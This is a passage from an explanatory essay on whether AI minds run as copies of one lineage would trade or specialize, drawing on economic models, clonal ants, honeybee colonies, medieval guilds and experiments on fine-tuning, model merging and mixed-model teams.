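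In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on the model, Goldfarb points out that headquarters also has knowledge that is hard to state. A franchise's headquarters often knows a great deal about marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already covers many local decisions. If AI made headquarters' knowledge transferable, a café owner might be able to leave the franchise and run the business alone. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could move outward from headquarters but still expect central ownership to prevail when the cafés depend heavily on one another.

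Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) presented a simpler version of the model, with one headquarters and one entrepreneur, in a talk also called *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. In this version, making the knowledge transferable allows headquarters to own everything, but headquarters isn't necessarily the better owner. That depends on how much each party's effort adds, both jointly and alone, and nobody has measured this for firms staffed by copies.

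If competing owners all had access to the same general knowledge, they would have less reason to buy it from one another. *A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs* (2025) predicts that chatbots will reduce comparative advantage that comes from differences in what people know. An independent café owner might stop paying a franchise for marketing advice but would still have to buy coffee.

### A patchwork of specialists

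*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), which Krier also co-authored, argues that general intelligence may first appear in a group of agents, none of which is general by itself. The paper calls this *patchwork AGI*. In its example, one agent takes on a financial report and asks a second to find news and company filings. A third extracts the figures, a fourth runs code to analyse them, and the first writes the summary. The group can produce a report that none of its members could produce alone.

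The paper gives two reasons to expect such groups. First, individual models have uneven abilities and still fail at some easy tasks. This reason weakens as models improve. Second, using the most capable model for every task is too expensive, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if the best models became much cheaper, a specialized model might still cost slightly less. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect progress to come largely from systems that send each task to a suitable agent.

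Lower running costs are a good reason to keep specialists, even if a universal learner could do all their jobs, but they are not a reason to draw those specialists from different lineages. The agents in the financial example differ mainly in their tools and instructions, so four instances of one model could fill all the roles. If a task needs a cheaper model, the same company could train a smaller one. Tomašev and colleagues write that agents may be copies of a single base model, which would reduce conflicts between them, and that one coordinator could communicate with every agent directly. They leave open when agents will coordinate through markets and when through deliberate cooperation.

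They do expect the cost of connecting agents to affect the result. If it stays high, the network will stay sparse. Common communication standards would let an agent find another with the skill it needs and perhaps buy that skill. By Coase's reasoning, the same standards could also make it easier for one company to connect its own agents, so they wouldn't necessarily lead to more trade between owners.

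For safety, the paper proposes that every agent in such a market, including any that another agent helped to create, carry an identifier linked to its verified legal owner. The identifiers are meant to make someone accountable for what each agent does. They would also make it possible to tell whether a large group of agents trading with one another had many owners or only one.

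## Evidence from clonal animals and family clans

Nobody can yet observe an economy of copied minds, so writers on both sides of the debate cite insect colonies or family clans as evidence. Some animals live in groups of near-identical copies, and for most of history many people learned their trades from relatives.

### Ants that clone themselves

The clonal raider ant has no queens. Each worker lays eggs that grow into clones of herself, and the workers in a colony lay at about the same time, so the young arrive in batches of the same age. Any worker can do any job, so in principle she could live alone. Ulrich, Saragosti and colleagues (2018) used this species in *Fitness benefits and emergent division of labour at the onset of group living* to test whether such similar workers would divide their work, and how large a group would have to be before they did.

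Researchers painted identifying marks on every ant and set up 112 colonies of one to sixteen ants. According to Inside Science's *Ant Experiment May Show the Origins of the Insects’ Teamwork* (2018), 32 cameras then followed the colonies for roughly 40 days. During part of that time, all the ants stayed in the nest and laid eggs. Later they looked after the larvae, and some went out to forage or dispose of waste. The researchers counted a colony as dividing labour if its ants behaved differently from one another and each ant kept to its own habits.

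Colonies of only six ants met this definition. In larger colonies, individual ants were more consistent and differed more from one another. Ulrich reports in *Emergent division of labor among clonal ants* (2019) that ants in larger colonies also lived longer and had more offspring, and that the offspring grew faster. Small colonies often left their larvae unattended, but larger ones almost never did.

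The experiment varied the number of ants, not how much they specialized, so the researchers needed a mathematical model to separate the two effects. In the model, most of the improvement in stability came from group size and a smaller part from division of labour, although the researchers had expected specialization to explain the larger colonies' success. Co-author Christopher Tokita says in Princeton University's *Ant-y social* (2018) that larger groups would have benefited even without any specialization.

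If two ants each spend half their time outside at random, the nest is empty a quarter of the time. With six such ants, it is empty less than 2% of the time, even if none specializes in nursing. Extra copies of a mind would bring the same benefit wherever work suffers because nobody is available.

The model also explains how clones could come to specialize. Each ant has a threshold for each task, such as how hungry the colony must be before she is likely to forage. The ant with the lowest threshold tends to forage first. The food she brings back reduces the colony's hunger, so the others seldom reach their thresholds. Small differences between ants are enough to produce specialization, and the ants don't have to negotiate or learn from one another.

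In *Division of labour in colony defence in a clonal ant*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in a different task. They placed a dead ant of another species in each of 36 colonies of four or eight clones, and repeated this three times. One ant met the dead ant 14 times in a trial and never tried to sting it, while another tried in 13 of 18 encounters. Aggressive ants tended to stay aggressive from one trial to the next, more so in the colonies of eight.

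Larger differences between ants don't always produce more specialization than small ones. In *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor*, Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2021) compared 120 colonies, some uniform and others an equal mixture of two types. Large and small ants behaved more differently when mixed than when kept apart. But two clonal lines, one of which normally spent more time at the nest, behaved more alike when mixed. Mixed-lineage colonies had clearly more division of labour than uniform ones in only half of the comparisons. One possible reason is that the more efficient line took on work that the other was failing to finish. These results don't show which colonies raised more young.

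The ants support Munger's claim that clones can come to specialize, but specializing may not make them more productive the way it did Adam Smith's pin-makers. *Specialization Does Not Predict Individual Efficiency in an Ant* (Dornhaus 2008) measured how quickly workers of another species gathered honey, protein and building material and carried the brood to a new nest. It found that specialists were no more efficient than the others. The economic case for copying minds also depends on being able to copy a skilled worker's brain. An ant colony can't duplicate an outstanding forager this way, because a clone inherits her mother's genes without her experience.

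### Bees with one father or many

A honeybee queen mates with about twelve males on average and stores their sperm, so her workers have one mother and many fathers. *Genetic Diversity May Be the Key to New Honey Bee Colony Success* (Mattila and Seeley, 2007) compared new colonies whose queens had mated with many males to colonies whose queens had mated with only one. The diverse colonies were more productive and survived better over the long term. In *Diversity and productivity*, Hayward (2007) quotes the entomologist Gene Robinson telling *Science* that earlier studies of diversity in hives had been inconsistent, and that this study was the longest and most comprehensive.

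Temperature control may be part of the explanation. *Honey bee nest thermoregulation* (2004) reports that colonies with several fathers tended to keep their brood at a steadier temperature than colonies with one. Bees cool the nest by fanning, and bees with different fathers start fanning at different temperatures. If they all started at 35°C, the whole hive might fan at once, cool the nest too much and then all stop together. When their starting temperatures vary, a few bees respond to a small rise in temperature and more join in if it continues.

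A lineage of copied minds could easily imitate this benefit. An owner could tell some copies to act at the first sign of trouble and others to wait, without having to find an unrelated mind. Resistance to disease would be harder to imitate, since a parasite that exploits a weakness in one copy can exploit it in all of them.

Later experiments have mostly supported a benefit from diversity, though not on every measure. Delaplane, Pietravalle and colleagues (2015), in *Honey Bee Colonies Headed by Hyperpolyandrous Queens Have Improved Brood Rearing Efficiency*, inseminated queens with sperm from 15, 30 or 60 males. Colonies in the two higher groups raised more brood per bee than those in the lowest, and fewer of their samples contained parasitic mites. Hagan and Delaplane (2020), in *How Many Mates Are Enough*, used 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 males. Their incomplete data showed differences in mites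 and brood. But *The Potential of Instrumental Insemination for Sustainable Honeybee Breeding* cites a study by Neumann and Moritz that found no statistically significant link between the number of mates and honey yield.

Workers can sometimes make up for a lack of variety. Large and small bumblebees usually do different jobs. *Body Size and Behavioural Plasticity Interact to Influence the Performance* describes an experiment that reduced size variation in 20 colonies. Some colonies did worse, but in others the remaining bees worked harder or specialized more, which apparently compensated for the missing sizes.

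Diversity also has drawbacks for insects. *Experimental increase of worker diversity benefits brood production in ants* reports the benefit named in its title, but also notes that mating with more males exposes a queen to disease and predators, and that workers from several queens may come into conflict because they are less closely related.

The bees are evidence that drawing on several lineages helps, but the lineages don't trade with each other. The males contribute their genes once, and the workers then live in one colony and share its food. A company that bought several unrelated AI models and ran them all itself would be in a similar position. Competition with other hives also keeps testing whether a hive's mixture of lineages works, while a single owner of all useful minds would have no rivals to test its mixture.

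### Learning a craft outside the family

Human relatives can pass on what they have learned, but it takes years. In *Clans, Guilds, and Markets*, De la Croix, Doepke and Mokyr (2016) argue that the choice of teacher affected how quickly economies improved before the Industrial Revolution. They model craft knowledge that people could pass on only by working together.

Each craftsman in the model has a production cost, and more knowledge means a lower cost. An apprentice studies with m masters and adopts the method of the best one. He then has an idea of his own, and uses it if it is better. Let k stand for the general level of knowledge, so that the average cost is 1/k, and let ν measure how good new ideas are compared with existing methods. If the masters are unrelated, the next generation's knowledge is

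k′ = (m + ν)k.

The m comes from how the model distributes costs among craftsmen. Under that distribution, the best of four randomly chosen masters is four times as good as the average one. An apprentice can't tell in advance which master is best, so he has to work with all of them.

If he learns only from his father, m is 1 and knowledge grows by the factor 1 + ν. A clan offers him uncles as well, but they all studied under the same elders and know nearly the same things. The only differences between them are the ideas each has had since. The growth factor g in a clan therefore satisfies

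(g − 1)(g − ν) = νm.

Suppose ν is 0.1. With one master, k grows by 10% per generation. With four masters from the same clan, it grows by about 33%, and with four unrelated masters it more than quadruples. Output would rise much more slowly than k. If it rises with the tenth root of k, as the model allows, output per craftsman grows by about 1%, 3% and 15% in the three cases. If nobody has new ideas, ν is zero and the clan makes no progress, but apprentices who study with unrelated masters can still spread the best existing methods.

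On the same figures, a clan would need 124 masters to match four unrelated ones. Hardly any apprentice could have studied with 124 relatives, but a lineage of copied minds could easily assign that many copies to one craft and, if merging worked, pool their discoveries. The formula assumes that each master's idea is independent of the others, so 124 copies would add much less if they tended to have the same idea.

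Copying the best fork, as in Shulman's training experiments, would spread its methods without apprenticeship, but it can only spread methods that some fork already knows. The owner would have to buy a better method from others or discover it independently. In the version of the model with well-functioning courts, parents pay unrelated masters to teach their children, so the model's fastest growth depends on trade in knowledge between families.

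Trading work for training is hard to arrange, because a master can use an apprentice as cheap labour and teach him nothing. Fathers want their own sons to do well, and a clan can punish an uncle who cheats. Strangers need someone else to enforce the bargain. De la Croix and colleagues argue that in medieval Europe this was often the guild, an association of all the masters in a craft.

Many European apprentices learned from strangers. By the seventeenth century, relatives trained only between 7% and 28% of London's apprentices. After their training, many craftsmen travelled as journeymen and picked up techniques in other towns. Nuremberg's metalworkers and Venice's glassmakers tried to forbid this to protect their methods, without much success. In China, by contrast, both guilds and apprenticeship followed clan lines.

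It is much less certain how far this explains Europe's economic lead. Guilds also restricted the number of apprentices to keep their members' incomes high, so in the model either guilds or clans can produce faster growth, depending on the parameters. Guilds always produce faster growth if apprentices have the same number of masters under both systems. Sheilagh Ogilvie, a critic of the favourable view of guilds, points out that technology advanced fastest after 1600 in the Netherlands and Britain, where guilds were relatively weak. De la Croix and colleagues accept this as a reason for caution, but argue that guilds could still have been better than clans where the state was too weak to enforce contracts.

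They also suggest why clans might have lasted. Clans did better than nuclear families that taught only their own children, so a society organized into clans had less to gain from setting up new institutions. Similarly, if a lineage of copies had good enough forks of its own, its owner might never set up the contracts and safeguards needed to learn from outsiders, even if outsiders knew more.

### Why industry weakened the clan

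In *Cooperate or Specialize*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson gives a different reason for the decline of clans. He writes that families cooperate especially well when they intermarry and live and work together for generations, and that farming societies made good use of this. But industry needed people to move to cities, change jobs and work fairly with strangers, all of which strong clans discouraged. In his view, industrial societies therefore had to suppress clans, and gained more from flexibility and specialization than they lost in cooperation.

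Hanson uses this history to argue against people who expect better cooperation to transform the economy. Some imagine future AIs showing each other their source code, or copies of one em cooperating perfectly, to escape the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating but both would do better if neither cheated. Hanson replies that such failures to cooperate are a tiny fraction of what goes wrong in an economy, and that we already have decent remedies, such as talking and reputation. This history is also why he expects em firms to be wary of copy clans.

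The post doesn't measure what industrial societies gained or lost by weakening clans, so the strength of its argument depends on how closely copy clans would resemble families. One reader objected that specialization and cooperation needn't conflict, since a hand is specialized and still works with the eye. But this analogy leaves out nepotism, in which people who make hiring decisions favour their relatives at an employer's expense.

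Copying would reduce the harm done by such favouritism. If a family firm insists on hiring a cousin as its bookkeeper and he is bad with figures, it can't retrain him at will and may have poor accounts for thirty years. A clan of copies could offer its best trained fork, and the employer would lose only the difference between that fork and the best outside bookkeeper.

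## Experiments on retraining and merging AI models

A clan can offer an employer a well-trained bookkeeper only if it can afford to train one. Researchers have measured what it costs to train AI models as specialists and how good those specialists are. They have also combined several forks into one model, and the merged models range from ones that lose almost no skill to ones that hardly work.

### Teaching a copy a new job

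The usual way to retrain a model is *fine-tuning*, which means training a copy further on examples from one kind of work. In supervised fine-tuning, the copy learns to imitate answers that someone has already written. In reinforcement learning, it attempts the task, and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely. Fine-tuning all the weights produces a second file as large as the first.

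An *adapter* is much smaller. The owner keeps the original weights unchanged and trains extra ones to add to them. In the most common design, the correction to a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights is the product of two narrow tables, each with 4,096 by 8 numbers. The original table holds almost 17 million numbers, while the narrow ones together hold about 65,000, or 0.4% as many. One processor can therefore hold the base model along with many adapters and switch between them from one request to the next. The firm with the thousand engineers could attach a legal adapter whenever a contract came in, and would not have to shut down a hundred engineers to make room for lawyers.

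*Distillation* makes a specialist cheaper to run. A large model, the teacher, answers many questions about one job, and the owner trains a smaller model, the student, to reproduce those answers. In the make-or-buy rule, distillation raises the retraining cost F and lowers the running cost c, so it suits work that comes up often.

*Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (2026) reports the cost of one narrow task, judging whether evidence supports a medical claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. Fine-tuning a small open model cost $0.35. Running it then cost $0.03 per 1,000 judgements, compared with $1.30 for OpenAI's older general model GPT-4o, so the training pays for itself after about 280 judgements. A task that still needed examples collected would cost more.

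The specialist and GPT-4o made different mistakes. When the search found no evidence about a claim that statins increase blood cholesterol, GPT-4o rejected the claim from its own knowledge of pharmacology, while the specialist correctly left the question open. But the specialist accepted a claim that male prisoners were ten times as likely as female prisoners to harm themselves, when the evidence showed that women were ten times as likely. Some of the fine-tuned models also did very badly on claims from a different dataset, so a fork that is cheap to train may be useful for only a small part of a profession.

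### Specialists against generalists

In 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a model trained for finance, and OpenAI's general model GPT-4 soon beat it on several financial tests. The same year, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft found that GPT-4 could beat models tuned for medicine with carefully designed prompts. Results like these supported the universal-learner argument, but the models involved are now several generations old.

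General models still beat medical models on some newer medical tests. On *LiveMedBench* (2026), the general model GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, well above the best medical model. Specialization seemed more useful for small models. MedGemma, a medical model with 27 billion weights, scored 5.9%, close to the 6.4% of Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Flash, though both scores are too low for the models to be much use to a doctor. MedGemma did better on *PsychiatryBench* (2025), where it averaged 78.5% against 80.2% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was strong on factual recall and weaker on open-ended tasks such as planning a patient's care.

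*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) found the opposite. Practising American doctors, who did not know which system wrote each answer, rated a specialized clinical tool above GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 for accuracy, usefulness and sourcing. An earlier study had found general tools ahead of the same product on several measures. The newer study focused on the needs of doctors who use such a tool, which may have favoured the specialized product. A clinical tool can also include components besides a model, such as a search engine for medical papers, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of specialized training.

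Comparing a specialist with the general model it came from is more informative. In *Medmarks* (2026), medical fine-tuning improved results on most datasets. But one medical model scored slightly lower than a newer general model on one half of the tests (0.552 to 0.559), though it scored higher on the other half. Its owner could repeat the fine-tuning on the newer model but would have to pay for it again. In *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), which tests critical reading of biomedical papers, the specialists scored about the same as the models they came from, and sometimes worse.

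An owner can also use general and specialist models together. In *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) combined general language models with specialist medical models and got better results on three clinical tasks than either kind achieved alone. They say the specialist models are better at analysing particular types of medical data.

The leading general models also have different strengths, and *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) found that none of them led on every kind of task. But across fourteen benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol's score averaged 97.6% of the best model's, so picking the best model for each benchmark would have raised that average by only 2.4 points. Picking a model for each question might add more, since two models with equal scores can fail on different questions.

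### Small models at a lower price

Specialized models look better once running costs are included. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents use large general models for many simple, repetitive steps, and that small models could do most of them. They work for Nvidia, which sells processors for models of every size, so they have a commercial interest in AI agents, though it isn't obvious which size of model Nvidia should prefer.

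*Exstill* (2026), a chip-design paper and so not a neutral source, cites estimates that a model with 7 billion weights costs 10 to 30 times less to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion, and that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the large-model calls in three open agent systems. Suppose all the calls cost the same at first, and small models that are 20 times cheaper then take half of them. The bill falls by a little under half, because the remaining large-model calls still cost as much as before.

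Part of this saving doesn't require specialization. In *AgentFloor* (2026), Gemma 4, a general model with 26 billion weights, completed roughly 60% of tasks, about as many as GPT-5. Compared with GPT-5, Gemma cost about 15 times less per completed task on a Mac and about 3 times less on a rented cloud processor. Some of the difference may be OpenAI's profit margin, since the comparison used its posted prices for GPT-5.

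Carelessly replacing large models with small ones can do more harm than good. *Skim* (2026) reports that swapping cheap components into agents that browse the web reduced average task success by 60%. The small models were nearly as accurate as the large ones when they saw only the part of a page that contained the answer, but much worse when they had to read the whole page. Errors also accumulate over the steps of a task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete twenty steps without a mistake about 82% of the time, but one that gets each step right 95% of the time will do so only about 36% of the time.

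### Why a new skill can erase an old one

For example, engineering and law might both depend on one weight that starts at 10, but engineering works best at 14 and law at 6. If the owner trains a fork in engineering and then in law, the weight rises to 14 and then falls to 6, and the fork gets worse at engineering, which is called *forgetting*. If the owner instead trains one fork in each field and averages them, the changes cancel out, which is called *interference*, and the weight returns to 10, too low for engineering and too high for law.

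Suppose law also needs a second weight to move from 10 to 14, while engineering doesn't depend on it. Averaging puts this weight at 12, so half of the legal fork's change to it survives. A real skill depends on many weights, and how much of the skill survives averaging depends on how many of those weights conflict with other skills.

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can severely weaken its other skills. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) started with a model of 7 billion weights that scored 48.9 on tests of conversation. A copy fine-tuned only on mathematics scored 15.7 on those tests. A copy trained on both mathematics and general examples scored 40.9, and it also did better at mathematics, scoring 41.9 rather than 33.6.

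Including some of a model's own outputs in its later training can also help it retain earlier skills. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models of 7 to 8 billion weights on a series of tasks. In the hardest case, ordinary fine-tuning lowered scores on earlier tasks by an average of 13.93 points. Adding the model's own outputs cut that drop to 0.65 points with a replay budget of 10%, and to 2.29 points with a budget of 1%.

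How much a model forgets also depends on the type of training. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, and that a model forgets more the further its behaviour moves from the original's. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same advantage in two families of language models and traced it to learning from the model's own attempts. Those attempts tend to be things the model was already likely to do, so its behaviour doesn't have to change as much. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), robot-control models learned a series of tasks by reinforcement learning with little forgetting, but forgot more with supervised fine-tuning.

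If these methods keep working on longer series of tasks, an owner could train one mind in engineering and then in law without merging anything. But reinforcement learning needs a reliable way to score each attempt, and a computer program is easier to score than a storekeeper's decision about damp cement.

### Adding the changes together

An owner who has trained several forks of one model can combine them by adding up what each of them changed:

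merged = base + λ × [(fork 1 − base) + (fork 2 − base) + …]

The computer applies this to every weight, and the owner chooses λ, which sets how much the changes count. With two forks and λ at one half, the result is a plain average. In the earlier example, raising λ to 1 would move the second weight to 14. The first weight would stay the same, because its changes of +4 and −4 cancel for any λ.

Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, ran 384 merging experiments on versions of Google's PaLM-2 with 1 billion to 64 billion weights. At 8 billion weights, merging two specialists forked from the plain model preserved 66% of their performance, and merging eight preserved 39%. For specialists forked from a version already trained to follow instructions, the figures were 91% and 86%. Larger models also tended to merge better. The tasks were fairly simple, such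 as summarizing a text or judging its sentiment.

Merging can go much worse with more heavily trained forks. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) averaged two public forks of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, one for mathematics and one for code. On simple mathematics problems, the mathematics fork scored 84.4 and the code fork 81.8, but the merged model scored 22.0. On a programming test, the code fork scored 59.8 and the merged model 13.4. Seven of the 22 merges they tried scored far below the base model.

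They also devised a repair that averages the forks' changes and removes the parts most likely to be noise. It brought the merged model back to 81.4 on the simple problems and 51.2 on the programming test. But on harder mathematics, the repaired model scored 30.2, compared with 53.6 for the mathematics fork. Even the code fork could do the simple problems, so the repair may have preserved the forks' shared abilities better than what the mathematics fork had learned on its own.

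Training one model on everything at once often works better than merging. *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) merged five specialists at a time, using models of 2 to 9 billion weights. When the tasks didn't conflict and had similar amounts of training, a jointly trained model outperformed the merged ones on those tasks. *Learning Not To Interfere* (Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues, 2026) got better merges by first adjusting each fork so that its changes affected other tasks less. This beat the best alternative methods by up to 2.9%.

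Merging more forks doesn't necessarily help much. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025), Hitit, Girrbach and Akata merged up to twelve public forks of each of four models with 3 to 8 billion weights. Only the simple formula above reliably improved on the base model, generally by less than 1%. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) found that most of the benefit comes from the first few forks. A clan that pooled the discoveries of 124 copies might therefore gain little from most of them.

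Merging is nevertheless good enough for commercial use. The company Cohere built *Command A*, a model with 111 billion weights, by averaging specialists that separate teams had trained. According to *Command A* (2025), the merged model performed nearly as well as the specialists in several fields. To prepare for the merge, the teams started all the specialists from the same instruction-following model and trained each on a little material from the other fields to keep them compatible. Even small differences in formatting could make one specialist damage another's performance, and the specialist that reasoned best sometimes produced a worse merge. Cohere concluded that consistency between specialists was more important than how good each one was. It then trained the merged model further to correct the remaining faults.

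### Keeping the experts side by side

Developers can avoid averaging most of the weights by using a *mixture of experts*, a model with several separate sets of weights. A small component called a router selects which sets process each piece of text.

Morrison and colleagues used this design to combine experts in mathematics, code, tool use and safety. The combined model scored within 2% of each expert in its own field and 49.1 overall, compared with 31.3 for the model they started from. Simple averaging after equally heavy training scored 6.5. Their method also reduces the computation needed to add a skill, because it requires training only one more expert and the router. If training each skill takes one unit of computation, adding ten skills takes about ten units. Retraining on all the material each time a skill is added would take 1 + 2 + … + 10, or 55 units.

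The combined model was worse at conversation than the original, scoring 38.7 to the original's 48.9. It also grew with every expert added and needed most of them active to perform well. With three of its five sets of weights active, its mathematics score fell from 56.2 to 19.5. An owner who adds many skills this way may therefore spend less on training but more on each task.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design to combine knowledge from owners who won't share their data. Each owner adds an expert to a copy of the same public model and trains only that expert on private material. Because the public part stays frozen, every expert learns to work with it and, indirectly, with the other experts. The owners then share only the trained experts.

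The researchers tested this with seven collections of text standing in for private data, including news, code and academic papers. The combined model scored 52.4 on average, compared with 42.4 for the public model. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on unrelated tasks, so an owner can withdraw an expert without doing much harm to the rest of the model.

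Sharing an expert can still expose some of its training data. When Shi and colleagues tried to make the combined model reproduce documents from its mathematics data, they succeeded with 0.7% of them, compared with 0.1% for a model that had never seen the data. They recommend extra privacy protection for sensitive material. Even an expert that revealed none of its data could be copied by whoever received it, so its owner would also need a contract.

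In the table, 100% means that the combined model matched the specialist in the specialist's own field.

| Experiment | Specialists combined | Weights in starting model | Specialist performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yadav and colleagues, plain base | 2, then 8 | 8 billion | 66%, then 39% |
| Yadav and colleagues, instruction-tuned base | 2, then 8 | 8 billion | 91%, then 86% |
| Lee and colleagues, plain average | 2 | 7 billion | mathematics 26%, code 22% |
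| Shi and colleagues, side by side | 7 | 7 billion | code 82%, mathematics 91%, news 104% |
| Morrison and colleagues, side by side | 4 | 7 billion | 98% to 101% |

### Hanson's doubt about merging

Hanson doubted that copies adapted to different tasks could be merged into one mind that kept everything they had learned. Experiments give him some support, because averaging tends to fail when the forks have changed a lot. When Morrison and colleagues averaged forks, the result scored 36.9 overall if the forks had lighter training and 6.5 if they had heavier training. Lee and colleagues trained one fork on Japanese web pages and another on biomedical abstracts. Further training at a higher learning rate made each fork better at its own subject but also made merging them destructive.

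Keeping experts side by side avoids much of this damage, though it is debatable whether the result is one mind in Hanson's sense, since each expert may still have only its own skills. But FlexOlmo can use different experts at different stages of processing the same word, and it did slightly better than the public model on general tests where no private expert had beaten that model. On one group of nine tests, the public model scored 68.7, the best private expert 64.7 and the combined model 70.8. This small gain suggests that the combined model does more than switch between experts.

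An owner of AI models can also skip merging and train one model on everything the forks learned from. Morrison and colleagues got their best overall score, 50.5, this way. This method requires a record of each fork's training. For a fork that had spent a year with clients, that record would include the clients' papers. An em's year of work would be even harder to pass on, because another em would presumably have to study it at something like the ordinary pace. The experiments measured skills such as arithmetic and programming, and none merged forks that had spent months learning different customers' habits.

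All the successful merges here started from a shared base. Two models trained separately from the beginning may store the same skill in different places, so averaging their weights can ruin both unless the corresponding parts are matched first. Merging is therefore more useful for combining a lineage's own forks than for absorbing an outsider's knowledge. To get that knowledge, the lineage's owner could try to distil the outsider's answers, if the outsider allowed it, or keep paying for them. With a design like FlexOlmo, a hospital and a bank could each train an expert using the same public model and still have something to sell each other, even though both experts would belong to one lineage.

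## Experiments comparing teams of copies with mixed teams

An owner can also keep its models separate and have several work on the same problem. The easiest team to assemble is several copies of the owner's best model. In the earlier trade example, B had work only if it was the best at some task per unit of compute. A team could be an exception, because a different model that is slightly worse at everything might still catch mistakes that all the copies make.

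### Why shared mistakes matter

Suppose the firm with the thousand engineers wants to know how much weight a bridge can bear, and averages several estimates. If the errors all have variance σ², and each pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the average of n estimates is

σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n).

Adding estimates shrinks the second term but not the first, because averaging can't remove a mistake that everyone makes. With ten estimates, 64% of the original variance remains if r is 0.6, and 28% if r is 0.2. At 0.6, even a million copies would leave 60%, the same as two equally accurate minds with a correlation of 0.2.

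The outsider may be less accurate, however. If the firm's own model has an error variance of 100 and the errors of two copies have a correlation of 0.6, the copies' average has a variance of 80. Replacing one copy with an outsider whose variance is 150 and whose correlation with the firm's model is 0.2 lowers this to about 75. If the outsider's variance is 200, the average's variance rises to about 89. Giving the firm's own model 70% of the weight reduces that to 79, but this is hardly better than using two copies, and it requires knowing how much to trust the outsider.

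Copies of a language model can disagree because the model generates its words partly at random. Asking one model the same question six times, which is called *repeated sampling*, can therefore produce six different answers. A mixed team is worth assembling only if it does better than repeated sampling.

### Six models, or one model six times

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which several models answer a question and other models improve and combine their answers. Using only openly available models, the system scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The score is the share of everyday requests for which a version of GPT-4 rates the system's response above a reference response.

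*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the variety of models was responsible for the gain. It used the same six models, which scored between 25.4% and 53.1% individually. A team with one answer from each model scored 59.1%, while a team with six answers from the strongest, WizardLM-2, scored 65.7%. Both teams used the same Qwen model to combine the six answers, so their budgets were similar. The winning team still mixed two lineages, because WizardLM-2 wrote the drafts and Qwen produced the final version.

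In their second experiment, Li and colleagues used three small models, one good at general knowledge, one at programming and one at mathematics. They compared 13 mixtures, each giving six answers, with six answers from copies of the best model for each subject. The copies scored higher in all three subjects. When the specialist also combined the answers, the copies averaged 63.8%, against 60.0% for the best mixture.

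The 63.8% result depends on knowing which specialist to use for each subject. The best single model across all three subjects averaged 59.7%, slightly below the best mixture. The result is therefore stronger evidence for sending each job to the right specialist than for relying on one model. Two of the three specialists came from the Qwen family and the third from another company, DeepSeek.

Li and colleagues also measured how much quality and variety mattered across about 70 combinations of models and randomness settings. Raising the average accuracy of the members by one standard deviation added 2.6 to 4.7 points to the team's score, depending on the subject. A one-standard-deviation increase in the variety of their answers added 1.4 to 2.8 points. Adding a weaker model usually increases variety but lowers average accuracy.

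In a smaller test, the researchers combined 30 answers from a Qwen model to general knowledge questions, then added answers from a second model. A Llama model of about the same ability raised accuracy by around 2%, while a DeepSeek model that was about 5% less accurate lowered it by more than 1.5%.

### Where mixing helped

In *X-MAS*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 27 models on five jobs, including planning, answering and checking, in five fields. They then took four team designs, some existing and some new, and filled each role with whichever of four models had scored best in that role. Three of these models were Qwen models and the fourth came from Mistral. The mixed teams averaged 2.3 to 5.7 points more than the best team built from a single model.

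The researchers reported much larger gains from combining an ordinary chatbot with a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. On 30 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, one team design scored 70% with both models, 23% with only the chatbot and zero with only the reasoning model. In the mixed team, the chatbot made the plan and the reasoning model did everything else. The reasoning model probably failed at planning, which requires a strict output format, rather than at mathematics, since it had answered 79% of mathematics questions correctly when it worked alone in the researchers' earlier tests.

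That is a gain from division of labour, and one lineage might achieve it by training a fork to plan. The two models were already somewhat related, because the reasoning model was a Qwen model retrained on DeepSeek's outputs.

Some of the reported gains are hard to attribute to mixing. The appendix lists the reasoning model in every role of the "mixed" debating team for the AIME, yet that team scored 57%, compared with 27% for the team that was supposed to use only that model. It also lists one Qwen model in every role of a "mixed" team for science questions, which still scored 6.4 points more than the all-Qwen version. Either the appendix is wrong or something else differed between the runs. Ye and colleagues didn't compare their teams with repeated sampling or equalize the amount of computation. They also tried five mixtures chosen without using their test results. Three did slightly better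 than the one-model teams, but one scored 24.8% on a mathematics test where the best one-model team scored 82%.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, first tested debate, in which several instances answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. They ran five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models, normally allowing six model calls per question. No method beat a single instance reasoning step by step in more than a fifth of the cases. They then sent each call at random to either GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.1 70B. The four methods they tested this way scored 2.7% to 8.2% higher than the average of their scores with each model alone.

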